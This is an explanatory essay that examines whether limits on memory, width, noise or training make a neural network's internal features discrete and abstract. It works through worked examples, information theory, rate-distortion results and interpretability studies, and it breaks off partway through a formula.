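# Do limits on computation make a neural network's internal representations discrete and abstract, and how could this be tested?

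## The claim and the background it needs

Interpretability is the study of what artificial neural networks compute between input and output. One question in the field is whether a network holds information as separate categories, roughly the way a language divides the world into words, or as graded quantities that shade into one another. A common argument for categories is that every network has limited memory and computing power, so it can't keep every detail of the world and must learn a small stock of categories instead. This argument has several separate steps, some much weaker than others.

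### Inside a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a grid of parameters, which are stored numbers that training gradually adjusts, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. The list a layer produces for a particular input is called an activation, and each entry in it is the output of one artificial neuron. A layer with 4,000 neurons has a width of 4,000, and its activation for a given photograph or sentence is one point in a 4,000-dimensional space.

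Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a neural network's parameters to a compiled computer program and its activations to the program's memory while it runs. A compiled program has no variable names, so anyone reverse-engineering it has to work out which stretches of memory belong together and then what each one stands for. Researchers face nearly the same problem with a network's activations, and Olah doubts that anyone can understand such a high-dimensional space without first breaking it into parts that make sense separately.

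Such a part is usually called a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, often as a direction. The further the activation lies along that direction, the more of the property is present. Researchers disagree about the exact definition. Some count any function of the input as a feature, but Olah objects that an arbitrary mixture of "car" and "cat" would then qualify just as much as "car" does. He prefers to define features as the independent units that make up a representation. That is sensible for his purposes, but it assumes that such units exist, which is part of what needs to be shown here.

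For example, a network might receive a temperature, such as 18.3 °C, and compute how far to open a heating valve. Before the later layers can use the temperature, it must pass through a narrow layer with only one neuron. That neuron's activation might rise steadily with the temperature, or it might stay near one of three values, for cold, mild and hot. Plotting the activation against the temperature would show which.

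To test how the later layers use the activation, which a plot can't show, researchers use a causal intervention. They run the network on an input, overwrite the activation at one layer, run the remaining layers from the altered value, and compare the output with the original. In the heating network, an experimenter could feed in 18.3 °C and raise the narrow layer's activation in small steps. If the valve opens slightly further with every step, the later layers are using the activation as a scale. If the valve stays still for several steps and then jumps, they are using it as a category, even if the plot looked smooth.

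Real networks have to represent far more than one temperature. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". A good representation of it should let a reader recover that the text is about tennis, that it names each of the two players, that the event took place in England and that the win was decisive. There are many more such properties than the few thousand dimensions of a typical representation. Superposition lets a network store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, three features can share a two-dimensional plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. It's easy to tell which features are active when only one or two are, but if all three are equally active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning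 that any one input involves only a few of the features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to separate such a mixture. It approximates each activation as a sum of different amounts of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If x is the activation (as a row of numbers), D the dictionary with one direction per row, and z the list of amounts, then x ≈ zD, where z is sparse, meaning almost all zeros. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. The method does not force the nonzero amounts to be all-or-nothing.

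### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument from scarcity runs as follows.

1. The system cannot hold or process all the detail in its inputs.
2. It therefore discards detail, instead of packing it in.
3. The best way to discard detail is to sort inputs into a few kinds.
4. Training finds that solution.

The conclusion is that the network's internal features are discrete and abstract. Roughly, a feature is discrete if it takes a few separate values, and abstract if each value covers many inputs whose differences the network ignores.

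The heating network shows that Premise 1 isn't automatically true, even of a layer one neuron wide. Temperatures from −20 to 40 °C, measured to the nearest tenth of a degree, have 601 possible readings, which fewer than ten bits can distinguish. If the computer stores the neuron's output as a 16-bit number, there are 65,536 bit patterns available, more than enough to give each reading its own. A layer with few neurons therefore doesn't have to lose information unless something else is also present, such as noise, coarse rounding, or many quantities sharing the same few neurons.

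Suppose the limit does constrain the network, because the network now receives humidity, air pressure, wind speed and fifty other readings, and the narrow layer has ten neurons. Premise 2 still doesn't follow, since superposition is a way to represent more features than a layer has neurons. If the network does discard something, it might drop the wind speed and keep the temperature to the tenth of a degree, or it might keep a slightly blurred copy of everything. Either would save space without sorting anything into kinds, so premise 3 needs its own argument. Premise 4 is a claim about training, which reduces a network's error by many small adjustments to its parameters. Those adjustments may not lead to the arrangement that is best in theory.

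### Who has argued this

The closest published version comes from a theory of decision-making. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, reject the usual view that abstraction is costly extra work, in which a mind first takes in the particulars and then groups them. They argue that abstractions arise because capacity is limited: a decision-maker that can't tell two situations apart will treat them as the same. In their model a decision-maker sees an observation and picks an action so as to maximise

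E[U] − (1/β) · I(action; observation).

Here E[U] is the expected payoff and I is the mutual information, the number of bits the action reveals about the observation. The parameter β sets the penalty on those bits. When β is large, the penalty is small and the decision-maker can tailor each action to what it observes. As β falls towards zero, it ends up taking the same action whatever it observes.

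Their simplest demonstration has two equally likely tasks and four possible actions. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, another does the reverse, a third gives 0.7 in both, and the last gives 0 in both. At β = 100, the best policy picks the specialised action for each task. At β = 1, it takes the 0.7 action regardless of the task, so it treats the two tasks as one and the mutual information is zero. The change is abrupt and occurs at about 1/β = 0.55.

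This example clearly illustrates how premises 1 to 3 work together, but it favours the claim because its world was already divided into two parts, with four actions to choose from. It therefore can't show that a limit would divide a continuous quantity such as temperature into categories. As the limit on bits tightens, the decision-maker first confuses its two specialised actions more and more often, and the merger comes later. For a while, then, the tighter limit produces noise and no new category. Genewein and Braun also computed the best policy with an algorithm that is guaranteed to reach it, so premise 4 plays no part. *A Dual Approach for Hierarchical Information-Theoretic Tree Abstractions* (2025) continues this line of work, and its abstractions are also policies that depend less and less on the exact state as capacity shrinks.

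People who work on AI alignment also discuss more informal versions. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post, argues from physics that computation always uses resources, so every mind is under pressure to compress. It describes concepts as clusters, which are a form of compression. *Research Agenda*, a proposal for building world-models that people can read, observes that humans' small working memory forces them to understand complicated things in chunks. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critic's post, grants that abstractions are useful when computing power is limited, but adds that a system able to model every detail could do without them.

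But some of the examples of compression in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* produce continuous variables rather than categories. The most striking example is an apple, which has roughly 10^25 degrees of freedom if described atom by atom, but which for many purposes can be described by a handful of variables such as position and momentum, both of which are continuous. Several of the techniques the post lists also compress data without sorting it into categories. Principal component analysis, for example, keeps only the few directions along which data vary most. Clustering is only one of many ways to save bits, so inferring "must categorise" from "must compress" assumes premise 3.

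### Natural abstractions, and two meanings of "discrete"

The best-known idea related to this argument is the natural abstraction hypothesis of the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth says that abstraction usually means summarising the information in one part of the world that matters "far away" from it. For example, someone predicting how a gas will push a piston needs its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of each molecule. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits the idea into three claims: that for most physical systems such summaries have far fewer dimensions than the system itself, that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, and that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same ones.

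Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this precise. They call a variable a natural latent over several parts of a system if the parts carry no further information about each other once the variable is known, and if any one part is enough to work out the variable. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can work it out from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the molecules in one chunk give you no further information about those in another. They prove that any other variable that accounts for all the dependence between the parts determines the natural latent. From this they expect systems with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents often, but they present that as an intuition, not as part of the theorem.

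Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a few studies found more similarity between the representations of powerful models than between those of weak ones. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* reports that a team at the Swiss university re-examined the idea and found a more complicated picture. Similarity between networks is little evidence either way about whether their representations are discrete and abstract, because two networks could represent temperature on the same smooth scale.

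Supporters of the hypothesis sometimes add that the set of natural concepts is discrete. On this view, a mind may use the concept "tree" or lack it, but there is no continuum of almost-tree concepts that it could learn by mistake. That would help to explain why babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which Wentworth and Lorell also stress. Sceptics reply that concepts ought to shift a little whenever a learner's goals, senses or training do. Supporters can answer that small shifts blur the edges of a cluster without creating a range of clusterings in between. For example, an algorithm might find six groups in some data or lump them into three, but it won't pass smoothly from one to the other.

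Whoever is right, Wentworth's hypothesis is about which concepts are available, not about whether a representation takes discrete values. Either kind of discreteness can occur without the other. Temperature is a single, well-isolated concept, and its values are continuous. "Warmer than 20 °C" has only two values, but there are other concepts as close to it as you like, such as "warmer than 20.1 °C" and "warmer than 20.01 °C". So even if the hypothesis is entirely true and concepts are discrete, the heating network's narrow layer could still vary continuously with temperature, like the mercury in a thermometer, and would then lack the discrete values that the argument from scarcity needs.

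### A finite vocabulary

The practical question is whether someone could write down a network's contents as a finite vocabulary. Peng and colleagues also compare the directions in a sparse dictionary to words, and each input to a situation that a few words describe. They prove that if an exact dictionary exists, and the inputs are varied enough to use its words in every combination, then any exact dictionary with fewer words must sometimes use at least twice as many to describe an input. For example, a single word for "tree beside a pavement" saves an entry but makes a tree standing alone harder to describe. They postulate that such a dictionary exists and test the consequences.

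Even a complete dictionary would not settle how much information each entry carries. Their largest dictionary has 131,072 entries, one per feature, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. If thirty features were active at once and each were simply on or off, at most 510 bits would specify everything the dictionary captures about the input, and a person could in principle read the list. If features also vary in strength, the list is still finite but no longer enough, because later layers may respond differently to weak and strong activation of the same feature. Some of what a network represents might also lie along curves in activation space, with no natural boundary between one entry and the next, so an inventory of that network would have to describe the shapes of those curves as well as list features.

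## What "bounded", "discrete" and "abstract" mean

The argument from scarcity depends on the words "bounded", "discrete" and "abstract", each of which has several meanings. A "bounded" network might have noisy neurons, few layers or a short training run. Its activations might be called "discrete" because they form clusters, even if later layers use them as a continuous scale. Unless each word keeps one meaning throughout, evidence for one version of the claim can be mistaken for evidence for another.

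### Four limits

An information limit caps the number of bits a layer can pass on about the input. The limit can come from noise in the activations or from storing each activation with only a few digits. The penalty on mutual information in Genewein and Braun's model is an information limit.

A width limit caps the number of neurons in a layer. A limit on computing time caps how many layers process each input and, for a language model that writes out its reasoning, how many steps it takes before answering. A training limit restricts what the network can learn. It can apply to the amount of data, the number of parameter updates, or the description length of the weights, which is the number of bits needed to write them down.

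A network can face any one of these limits without the others. A twenty-digit number takes only 67 bits to write down, so a layer can hold it, but finding its prime factors takes many steps of calculation. A network with few layers would have all the information about the factors, since the number determines them, but couldn't use it. Extra layers can't recover a wind speed that an earlier, noisy layer has lost. A network with more than enough bits and layers may still ignore humidity if humidity never changed in its training data.

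Description length is probably the least familiar of these limits. The heating network from the previous section could set its valve using a table with 601 entries, one per temperature reading, or a straight line with two parameters. Both could produce identical outputs, but the table takes far more bits to write down. A tight limit on description length would therefore favour the line. Because the line represents temperature as a scale, such a limit can push a network away from categories.

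### Why width alone does not limit information

Suppose the heating network's one-neuron layer has to carry two readings, temperature and humidity, each a whole number from 0 to 99. The neuron can multiply the temperature by 100 and add the humidity, so 18 degrees and 47 per cent become 1847, from which both readings can be recovered exactly. A third reading would need two more digits. Since a real number can have infinitely many digits, a noiseless neuron with perfect precision could hold any number of readings.

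Ordinary weights have much the same effect, even when nobody chose them for that purpose. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) considers deterministic networks, which involve no randomness when they run. Such a network can encode its input in extremely fine variations of the activation, even when its deeper layers have fewer neurons. If the input X varies continuously, the mutual information I(X;Z) between the input and the activation Z is then infinite.

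According to *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021), the mutual information is infinite if every neuron's nonlinear function either changes distances only by bounded factors (is bi-Lipschitz) or has a continuous slope that is always positive, as tanh and sigmoid do. ReLU meets neither condition because it outputs zero for every negative number. But Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, note that the mutual information is infinite for ReLU networks too.

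With a finite dataset, the mutual information I(X;Z) is finite but hardly more informative. If every input produces a different activation, however slight the differences, I(X;Z) equals the logarithm of the number of inputs. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, that is 12 bits both before and after training, whatever the network has learned.

Noise does set a bound on information. If random noise with a typical size of 100 disturbs the neuron that holds 1847, the humidity is gone, while the temperature survives to within a degree or so. Claude Shannon's formula for a noisy channel makes this exact. If a neuron's activation has variance P and the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) with variance N, the neuron can carry at most

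½ · log₂(1 + P/N) bits.

If P is a hundred times N, a neuron can carry 3.3 bits, enough to distinguish about ten levels. Width now matters, because a thousand such neurons with independent noise can carry up to a thousand times as much information.

Goldfeld and colleagues added noise of this kind to every hidden neuron of small networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks made 50 errors on average without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and about 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The milder noise barely affected accuracy, which suggests that the networks relied little on the fine variations that make the mutual information infinite.

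Finite precision also bounds the number of states a layer can have, though often very loosely. Lorenzen and colleagues point out that a layer of d neurons stored at k bits each has at most 2^(kd) possible states. Ten neurons at only 4 bits each have 2⁴⁰ possible states, more than a trillion. They trained networks at low precision to make information loss measurable, but the networks with many neurons in each layer lost no information.

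The bound may also lie in the later layers, which read the activation. Suppose they magnify a change in the activation at most L times, and output changes smaller than ε don't matter for the task. Then two activations closer together than ε/L are interchangeable for the task. If the activation ranges from 0 to 1, L is 10 and ε is 0.1, the network can use only about 100 levels. The finer detail is still in the layer, though, and a researcher could find it with a more sensitive decoder. So when someone reports that a network has lost a detail, it matters whether the detail is gone from the layer or the later layers just don't respond to it.

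### Three senses of "discrete"

A representation is statistically discrete if its activations fall into separate clusters. The simplest test is to plot a histogram of the activations along some direction and look for gaps or several peaks. Two Gaussian clusters of equal size and standard deviation σ show two peaks only if their centres are more than 2σ apart. At 6σ, there is almost nothing between them. The distance between centres divided by σ is therefore a reasonable score for how discrete the representation is.

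This score depends on the inputs. If someone reads a mercury thermometer only at noon in July and at midnight in January, the readings will form two clusters, even though the height of the mercury varies continuously. The inputs need to cover the range between the supposed categories, because otherwise the clusters may come from the dataset rather than the network.

Some researchers look for clusters using mutual information, which they usually estimate by dividing each neuron's range into bins. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) illustrates how the estimate depends on bin width with a picture of clustered points on a grid. If the grid squares are wider than the spacing within a cluster but narrower than the gaps between clusters, the estimate mostly reflects the number of clusters. If the squares are wider than the gaps, most points share a square and the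 estimate falls to nearly zero. Goldfeld and colleagues show that with very narrow bins, the estimate reaches 12 bits, the maximum for a dataset of 4,096 inputs.

They conclude that earlier researchers who saw the binned estimate fall during training were seeing activations cluster, not information disappear. Adding noise makes the mutual information well defined, but its interpretation is still geometric. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a fall in mutual information then means that the noise clouds around different inputs overlap more. The estimates are still useful because the statistical sense concerns clustering, but a researcher who wants to measure gaps should vary the bin width or measure the gaps directly.

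A representation is functionally discrete if the network's output stays nearly constant within regions of activation space and jumps at the borders between them. We can measure this by moving the activation in steps, as in the heating network, along the straight path a + t(b − a), where a and b are the activations that two inputs produce and t goes from 0 to 1. At each step we record the slope, which is how much the output changes per step. One summary is the share of the total change that falls within the steepest tenth of the path. That share is 10 per cent if the output changes at a constant rate and close to 100 per cent if it jumps suddenly.

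An S-shaped curve alone doesn't show that a representation is discrete. Classifiers and language models end with a function that converts scores into probabilities, and this function produces flat ends and a steep middle even when the scores change at a constant rate, so recording the slope of the scores as well is useful. The path may also cross parts of the space that no real input reaches.

A related effect occurs in the mapping from the input to the layer. People find it easier to tell apart two stimuli on either side of a category boundary than two equally different stimuli within one category, which psychologists call categorical perception. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, derive the same effect for networks that learn to classify. They use Fisher information, which is large where a small change in the input makes a large difference compared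 with the noise. They show that optimal learning makes the Fisher information of the network's activations follow that of the category probabilities.

To see how strong the effect might be, suppose the heating network learns to label temperatures as "warm", and the probability of that label at T degrees is p = 1/(1 + e^−(T−20)). The Fisher information of the label is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 20 °C and about 0.0066 at 25 °C. If the activations match it and the noise is constant, a one-degree change moves the activation about six times further at the boundary than it does five degrees above. The scale is squashed within the category, but it hasn't become flat, so this is a matter of degree. (In more complicated cases, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal find, the most sensitive point lies near the boundary and not exactly on it.)

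Their result also doesn't require very scarce resources. They assume weak noise and derive the effect for wide networks, which have plenty of capacity. The categories come from the task, which requires the network to output a class. A network trained to output the temperature itself would have no class boundary to stretch its activations around.

A representation is descriptively discrete if you can replace the activations with a finite set of states or codes and keep the network's behaviour. The measure is how much worse the network does after the replacement. A useful scale is

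(loss with codes − original loss) / (loss with one average activation − original loss),

where the loss is the network's prediction error. A score of 0 means that the codes preserve everything, and 1 means that they do no better than giving the later layers the same average activation for every input.

Even a continuous quantity will pass this test with enough codes, however. If a temperature varies evenly over 60 degrees and you round it to the middle of one of K equal intervals, the typical error is 60/(K√12) degrees. That is 5.8 degrees for three codes, 2.9 for six and 0.29 for sixty. Each doubling of K halves the error, which never suddenly vanishes. If the neuron took only three values, three codes would remove nearly all the error and a fourth would add almost nothing. A sharp bend in the curve of loss against K is therefore evidence for discreteness, while a low loss at one large K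 is weak evidence. The difference between discrete and continuous is even clearer with several continuous quantities, because halving the error in each of ten independent quantities takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many codes.

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) tested a finite description of networks for which the right answer was known. He trained small transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, on sequences from a process that moves at random between four hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. He then grouped the activations at one layer into four clusters, replaced an activation with the centre of a cluster, and compared the network's prediction with the exact distribution of symbols for the matching state. He measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

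When the hidden state was fairly easy to infer from the symbols, using the right centre reduced the mismatch from 0.785 to 0.323, and using a wrong centre raised it to 0.938. The four codes therefore had roughly the intended effect, but a good deal of mismatch remained. When the symbols carried little information about the hidden state, replacing an activation with one from a different cluster changed the output barely more than replacing it with one from the same cluster.

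He also ran the clustering on an untrained transformer. In the easy version, its four clusters recovered the rules for moving between states almost as well as the trained network's clusters, with an error of 0.120 compared with 0.114. Much of the apparent structure was already available from the input and the architecture, and a researcher without this control would have credited it to learning. The experiment is small, with two-layer networks and five random seeds per condition, but other studies could easily use the same control.

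Abdullah X mentions two earlier results that help separate the senses. Tamkin and colleagues forced networks to use discrete codes during training and could then steer the networks' behaviour through those codes. This shows that a network can work with a finite code, but leaves open whether an unconstrained network would adopt one. Torre and colleagues found that recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from step to step, can use continuous activations to imitate a process with discrete hidden states, so discrete data don't guarantee discrete activations.

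The functional sense implies the descriptive one. If the output is exactly constant within each of a few regions, one value per region is enough to reproduce it, even if the activations themselves are evenly spread. Clustering implies neither of these senses. Temperature readings may form three clusters, each with some width, and if the valve responds to a reading's exact place within its cluster, replacing the reading with the cluster's centre changes the valve's response. The argument from scarcity is most interesting in the functional and descriptive senses, because they concern what the network does with its activations.

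### Two conditions for abstraction

The previous section roughly defined a feature as abstract if each of its values covers many inputs whose differences the network ignores. A more careful definition requires that the feature leave out detail irrelevant to the task and that what remains carry over to new contexts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a stricter notion, causal abstraction, to define what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. Causal abstraction also requires that intervening on the network give results that match those of the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

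A researcher can check whether a detail has dropped out by training a decoder to recover it from the activations. For example, a network that recognises digits doesn't need the slant of the handwriting. If a decoder can't recover the slant better than chance, at the noise and precision the network runs with, the slant has probably dropped out. If the decoder succeeds, the later layers may still ignore the slant, which the researcher can test with an intervention.

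The usual test for carrying over, called cross-condition generalisation, comes from neuroscience. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys responding to four familiar images. For each image, a monkey had to either release a button or keep holding it, and a correct response earned a reward for only two of the images. The rules came in two sets, or contexts, which switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions.

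1. Choose a variable that divides the eight conditions into two groups of four, such as one context against the other. There are 35 ways to divide them.
2. Set aside one condition from each group.
3. Train a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the neurons' activity with a cut-off, to tell the groups apart on trials from the other six conditions.
4. Measure how often the classifier is right on the two conditions it has never met.
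5. Repeat this for all 16 ways of setting aside one condition per group, and average the scores.
6. Move each condition's cloud of trials to a random position, keeping the overall spread the same, and compute the score again. Many such random arrangements show what chance looks like.

An ordinary decoding test also keeps some trials for testing, but they come from the same conditions as the training trials. Shortly after an image appeared, an ordinary decoder could read the context from one part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex with about 90 per cent accuracy, while the cross-condition score was at chance. The neurons carried the context, but a decoder had to learn how to read it afresh for each condition.

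Suppose four conditions lie at the corners of a square, with context running from left to right and reward from bottom to top. A classifier trained to tell the contexts apart using the two bottom corners will draw a vertical line between them, and the same line separates the two top corners. If the four points instead lie at random positions in a space with many dimensions, a classifier trained on all four can still separate the contexts, but one trained on only two can't be expected to classify the other two better than chance.

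Bernardi and colleagues also compute a parallelism score, which measures the same geometry without training a classifier. They find the direction from one value of the variable to the other in each condition, then average the cosines of the angles between these directions. The score is 1 for the square, because its two left-to-right directions are parallel, and near 0 for random points in many dimensions. A high score usually goes with good generalisation, but doesn't guarantee it.

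The square doesn't require clusters, since the two corners that share a context are as far apart as two neighbouring corners that don't. Just before an image appeared, all three brain areas passed the test for context, but Bernardi and colleagues note that they would have found abstraction only in the hippocampus if they had looked only for clusters. There is also some evidence that the format matters for behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes, the cross-condition score for context fell by 0.07 to 0.11, depending on the area, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not drop significantly.

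However, the cross-condition test measures only whether a decoder trained on some conditions works on others. In a companion simulation, Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Of the 35 ways to divide the digits into two equal groups, only those two passed the test. But an ordinary decoder could read all 35 from the last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 96 per cent. The network had put the two variables it needed into an abstract format and kept a lot of detail that the task didn't require. A high cross-condition score is therefore not evidence that a network has discarded information.

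*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (2023) studied what produces such formats. Johnston and Fusi scrambled five continuous variables into an input with close to 200 dimensions and trained networks to answer yes-or-no questions about them. Each question divided the five-dimensional space in two with a randomly placed flat boundary. After training the networks, they fitted a classifier on one half of the space and tested it on the other half. They also fitted a linear regression in the same way, which is a stricter test because it has to recover the variable's actual value.

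The results depended on the number of tasks. With eight tasks, the classifier was more than 90 per cent correct on the unseen half. With nine, the regression explained more than 80 per cent of the variance, although the networks had learned only from yes-or-no answers. This is because the answers to many questions about the same five variables are correlated. P tasks on D variables need an internal representation with only about min(P, D) dimensions, and training strengthens a component with about that many dimensions. Once there are more tasks than variables, this component has to reflect the variables themselves.

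When Johnston and Fusi divided the space into a grid and randomly assigned each cell "yes" or "no", the questions no longer had a common structure and the abstract format didn't appear. But networks trained on 15 of the original tasks plus more than 45 grid tasks still had a strongly abstract format.

This bears on the argument from scarcity in two ways. First, changing the network's width and depth had only minor effects on the scores, and the format still appeared when every layer was as wide as the input. So, at least in these small simulations, a narrow layer wasn't necessary and having many related tasks was enough. Second, discreteness and abstraction, which are often treated as a single property, moved in opposite directions as the number of tasks grew. With one or two tasks, the activations along a task's output direction formed two separate peaks, and the networks seemed to discard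 most of what the tasks didn't need. With ten tasks, the peaks came closer together and the values looked more continuous, but the networks generalised much better to new tasks.

### Hard cases

An average temperature is abstract and continuous. Suppose a network receives temperature readings from fifty rooms and keeps only their mean. It can no longer tell a building with half its rooms at 16 °C and half at 24 °C from one where every room is at 20 °C. The mean is abstract because it omits this detail and because a rule based on it, such as "open the valve when the mean is below 19 °C", works in any building where the mean is what matters. It is continuous because it can take any value in its range, and nothing so far suggests that it should be limited to discrete steps.

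A hash code is discrete but not abstract. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, and changing one letter of the input gives an unrelated string. An 8-bit hash has only 256 values, so each value covers an enormous number of inputs and ignores their differences. A hash code therefore satisfies the rough definition of abstraction from the previous section. But it discards useful and useless detail alike, and a classifier that has learned which of a hundred codes came from sports articles can't use that to classify a code it hasn't seen. This is the main reason for the condition about new contexts.

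An object category such as "chair" can be both discrete and abstract. It leaves out colour, angle and lighting, and it either applies or doesn't, apart from borderline cases such as some stools. We can't assume that a particular network's representation of "chair" is abstract without testing it, because the network might have one code for chairs in kitchens and an unrelated one for chairs in gardens. A researcher could train a classifier to tell chairs from tables using the network's representations of indoor photographs, then test it on those of outdoor photographs.

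Raw pixels are neither discrete nor abstract in the senses used here, although each pixel usually has only 256 possible values. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels takes 6,272 bits to store, so it has far too many possible states for a list of them to be useful as a vocabulary. Pixels also keep every detail, and what is learned from them in some cases carries over badly to others. Johnston and Fusi found this when they applied their tests to the pixels of chair pictures and simple shapes. The pixels contain a chair's position and rotation, but the two are tangled together. Finite precision makes everything on a computer discrete in a trivial sense, so anyone who claims that a representation is discrete needs to say how many states it has and how that number compares with the number of inputs.

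The seven weekdays are the hardest case to classify. Suppose a network places them at equal intervals round a circle, 51.4 degrees apart, as researchers have measured in some language models. The representation is statistically discrete because the activations form seven clusters with clear gaps, and seven codes are enough to replace them. But the layout also contains relations between the days that a list of seven names doesn't. On a circle of radius 1, Monday is 0.87 from Tuesday and 1.95 from Thursday, and "three days later" is the same rotation from any day. Whether the representation is functionally discrete depends on the later layers. If someone moves the activation gradually from Monday towards Tuesday, the output could switch abruptly from one day to the next or change gradually, and you can't tell which from the positions of the seven points.

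The circle also shows a weakness in the tests for abstraction. The rule "one day later" applies to every day of the week, but the arrows from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday are 154 degrees apart, so they point in nearly opposite directions. This would lower the representation's parallelism score, and a linear decoder that learned the order of the days from Monday to Thursday would make errors on Saturday and Sunday.

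## Limits on information: when the best code has a few values

According to premise 3 of the argument from scarcity, the best way to discard detail is to sort inputs into a few kinds. We can test this with rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of compression that tolerates some error, because it identifies the best code for a given source and number of bits. For some sources the best code has a few values, while for others it is a continuous scale with noise added.

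### The least error for a given number of bits

Let X be the input and Z the code that replaces it. The distortion D is the average error of the replacement, which here means the average of (X − Z)². The rate is the mutual information I(X;Z). The rate-distortion function R(D) is the lowest rate that keeps the error down to D:

R(D) = minimum of I(X;Z) over all codes with E[(X − Z)²] ≤ D.

Some of these codes are random, so the same input can get a different value of Z each time it is encoded. Sorting inputs into categories is the special case in which Z has few values and a given input always gets the same value.

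For a Gaussian source with variance 1, the function is R = ½ log₂(1/D) when D is at most 1, so one bit gives D = 0.25. The code that achieves this multiplies X by 0.75 and adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.43. Its output is also Gaussian, with a single hump and no gaps, so it contains no categories.

A single noisy neuron can do this. If the noise has a third of the variance of the signal, Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit. The neuron passes on X plus noise, the later layers multiply the result by 0.75, and the average squared error is 0.25. The best two-valued code also uses one bit, but its average squared error is 0.36. It replaces every positive input with 0.80 and every negative one with −0.80, the values that Cover and Thomas give in their textbook on information theory.

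Discrete codes can match the noisy neuron if they encode many inputs together. Shannon (1959) showed that codes for long blocks of inputs can come as close to the rate-distortion limit as you like. But a code for a hundred Gaussian numbers at one bit each picks one entry from a list of 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, which is finite but far larger than a small set of categories. So premise 3 is false for a Gaussian quantity.

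### When the input stays within an interval

Outdoor temperatures, pixel brightnesses and probabilities have a lowest and a highest value, unlike a Gaussian variable. For bounded sources like these, the best code under squared error typically has only finitely many values. In engineering, Fix reported this discreteness in 1978 and Rose developed the theory in 1994.

Economists came across it through rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims proposed, in which people have a limited capacity for processing information. Matějka and Sims (2011), in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems*, wanted to explain why grocery prices stay fixed for a while, jump, and often return to exactly the same earlier price. A fixed cost of changing a price would explain the waiting but not the return. In their model, a decision-maker tracks a target X with a response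 Z and maximises

E[U(|X − Z|)] − (1/β) · I(X;Z).

This is the same trade-off as in Genewein and Braun's model, with a payoff U that depends on the size of the error. Here I(X;Z) is in nats, where one nat is 1.44 bits, and 1/β is the price of a nat. Matějka and Sims prove that the best response takes finitely many values under three conditions:

1. The target never leaves some bounded interval.
2. The payoff never rises as the error grows, and it isn't constant.
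3. The function e^U is positive and analytic on the whole real line, meaning that around every point it equals a convergent power series.

Squared error satisfies the last two, since U = −(X − Z)² makes e^U a bell curve. The proof uses a function of z that the optimum must satisfy,

F(z) = ∫ h(x) e^(−β(x−z)²) dx,

where h(x) is never negative and is zero outside the interval. F must equal 1 at every value the code uses. If the code used infinitely many values, they would have to crowd together somewhere in the interval, and an analytic function that equals 1 at infinitely many crowded points equals 1 everywhere. But F falls to zero far from the interval, so the code can't use infinitely many values.

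A second theorem covers targets with unbounded range, provided that their density is also analytic and that e^(βU) has a finite area and falls off on both sides. If X could be the sum of another variable and independent noise whose density is proportional to e^(βU), the best response has the distribution of that other variable. Otherwise, its values are isolated points. Under squared error the noise is Gaussian with variance 1/(2β), and a Gaussian target can be written as such a sum whenever its variance is larger than that. When its variance is not larger, the best response is always the target's average. As the limit on information tightens, the best code for a Gaussian target therefore shrinks smoothly from a continuum to a single value, without ever having just two or three values.

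The best code can still be discrete when the distribution has no ends. The Cauchy distribution has a hump like a Gaussian, but its tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. It fails the test however heavily information use is penalized, so its best code consists of infinitely many separate values. When Matějka and Sims computed solutions for a truncated version, most of the probability fell on the response 0, with a few rare responses further out, so the decision-maker ignores ordinary fluctuations and attends only to extreme ones.

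A small change to the target can make the optimum discrete instead of continuous. In another of their examples, the target is Gaussian with a standard deviation of one third, cut off at −1 and 1. The cut removes only about 0.3 per cent of the probability, but the best response, which would otherwise be continuous, then has three values at 0.33 nats and five at 0.39 nats.

These values also don't have sharp borders. Three equally common categories with sharp borders would carry 1.58 bits, whereas the three-valued code carries 0.48, because the same target often gets different responses. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, give the general form of the best response:

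p(z|x) = q(z) e^(βU(z,x)) / (a normalising constant),

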